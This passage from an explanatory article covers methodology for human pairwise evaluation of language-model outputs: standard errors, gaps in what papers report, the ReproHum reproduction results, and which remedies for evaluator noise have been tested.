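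Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a simpler protocol. About 65 people judge 800 items, with the two answers to each prompt shown in random order. They choose the answer they prefer, with one of two strengths of preference, or a tie, which counts as half a win. With the example's variances, the standard error would be 2.1 points, close to the 1.8 for independent votes, because so many people take part. Cohere also found that accounting for strength of preference did not change the ranking of its models.

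### What papers report

Readers can judge a result only if they know how the researchers obtained it. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers in which human evaluators judged longer generated texts, all from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. About a fifth used pairwise comparison.

| Information | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
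| Qualities the evaluators judged | 98% |
| Number of samples | 85% |
| Number of evaluators | 77% |
| Guidelines given to the evaluators | About 50% |
| Agreement between evaluators | 46% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence intervals | 9% |
| A power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details on Mei and colleagues' list. Even that count is generous, because they credited any mention, however brief. Good reporting is hard even for specialists. Mei and colleagues' own template paragraph gives their agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, but their methods section gives it as 81%.

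The typical study also has few evaluators. Among papers that reported the numbers, the medians were three evaluators and 170 samples. If three people judged the same 170 pairs of answers, the standard error in the earlier example would be 6.3 points, compared with 2.2 if the votes were independent. Such a study could easily fail to distinguish a true win rate of 60% from an even split.

A report on pairwise comparisons should describe the evaluators and how the researchers recruited them, quote the exact question and answer options, and state the tie rule. It should also say how many people judged each item, how many items each person judged, and whether the uncertainty intervals account for repeated judgments of the same item and by the same person.

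The study should publish each vote with an anonymous code for the evaluator and a record of which answer came first. Otherwise nobody can apply a different tie rule or check whether a few people determined the result. Jha also wanted to compare evaluator pools in HelpSteer2, but the dataset contained only combined scores, without the evaluators' identities.

A ranking should also show which models the study can't separate. Suppose A leads B by 5 points, B leads C by 5, and the margin of error for each difference is 8. The study can separate A from C, which differ by 10 points, but not A from B or B from C. Numbering the models first, second and third would hide the uncertainty about B's position, while declaring all three tied would hide A's lead over C. A table of the differences between models, with an interval for each, avoids both problems.

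### Attempts to repeat human evaluations

Most human evaluations omit details that other researchers would need to repeat them. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites an estimate that researchers could repeat only about 5% from public information alone. In the ReproHum project, laboratories repeat published evaluations using additional information from the original researchers. Belz and colleagues report eight such repeats from 2025, covering six experiments.

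| What evaluators did | Evaluators in each repeat | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the paraphrase closer in meaning | 120 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Chose the best and worst of four summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Chose the better of two summaries | 4 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Rated readability from 1 to 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Rated preservation of meaning from 0 to 100 | 6 | 6 of 15 |
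| Marked definitions as containing errors or not | 2 | 1 of 3 |

Five of the eight repeats put every pair of systems in the original order. For the two summaries, the repeat that named a different winner was effectively a draw. One system won about 49% of comparisons and the other 46%, with the rest tied, and the study had fewer than 70 items. Belz and colleagues also had LLMs redo the evaluation, and the LLMs picked the original winner. That is weak evidence, since LLMs may favour one system for reasons that people don't share.

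In the readability experiment, all three systems kept their order but scored between 0.6 and 0.9 points lower the second time, apparently because the new evaluators were stricter. Whether a study is reproducible therefore depends on whether one needs the scores or only the ranking.

In an earlier repeat study, *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024), evaluators ranked three explanations of fact-checking verdicts for each of 40 claims. The results were similarly reassuring and supported the original study's main conclusions despite small differences.

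Across the repeats from 2023 to 2025, studies with more evaluators tended to have more reproducible scores. Belz and colleagues measured how much scores varied between each original experiment and its repeats, as a percentage of the average score. This variation was below 23% in 13 of the 14 experiments with at least seven evaluators. It averaged 16% when people compared outputs and 23% when they rated each one separately. These figures don't show how much adding evaluators would improve a particular study, because the experiments differed in many other ways, including task difficulty. Large groups often did simple tasks, while the two people who checked scientific definitions had a hard one.

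### Which remedies researchers have tested

The best-tested advice comes from the translation study by Riley and colleagues, which supports having one person judge every system's output for a text, and rating more texts instead of rating the same ones twice. Nobody has run the same comparison for chatbot answers. Analysing votes by evaluator and prompt changes the error estimates, as the story study shows, but it doesn't improve the votes themselves.

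Other common advice is plausible but has less evidence behind it. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends short sessions, practice with example items and judging different qualities in separate passes, but it doesn't measure how much these steps change a ranking. It also suggests using 50 to 100 expert labels to correct a much larger set of cheaper ones. With 100 labels, an error rate near 20% has a margin of about 8 points either way, which is too imprecise to correct a comparison of closely matched models. Belz and colleagues note that papers still leave out necessary information even though conferences have introduced author checklists.

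Researchers could test much of this advice by randomly assigning evaluators to different conditions. For example, half could judge 10 items per session and the other half 40, and both groups could judge some items again two weeks later. Detecting a rise in repeat agreement from 68% to 75% would take about 650 repeated items per group. None of the studies of repeat agreement described earlier collected nearly that many.
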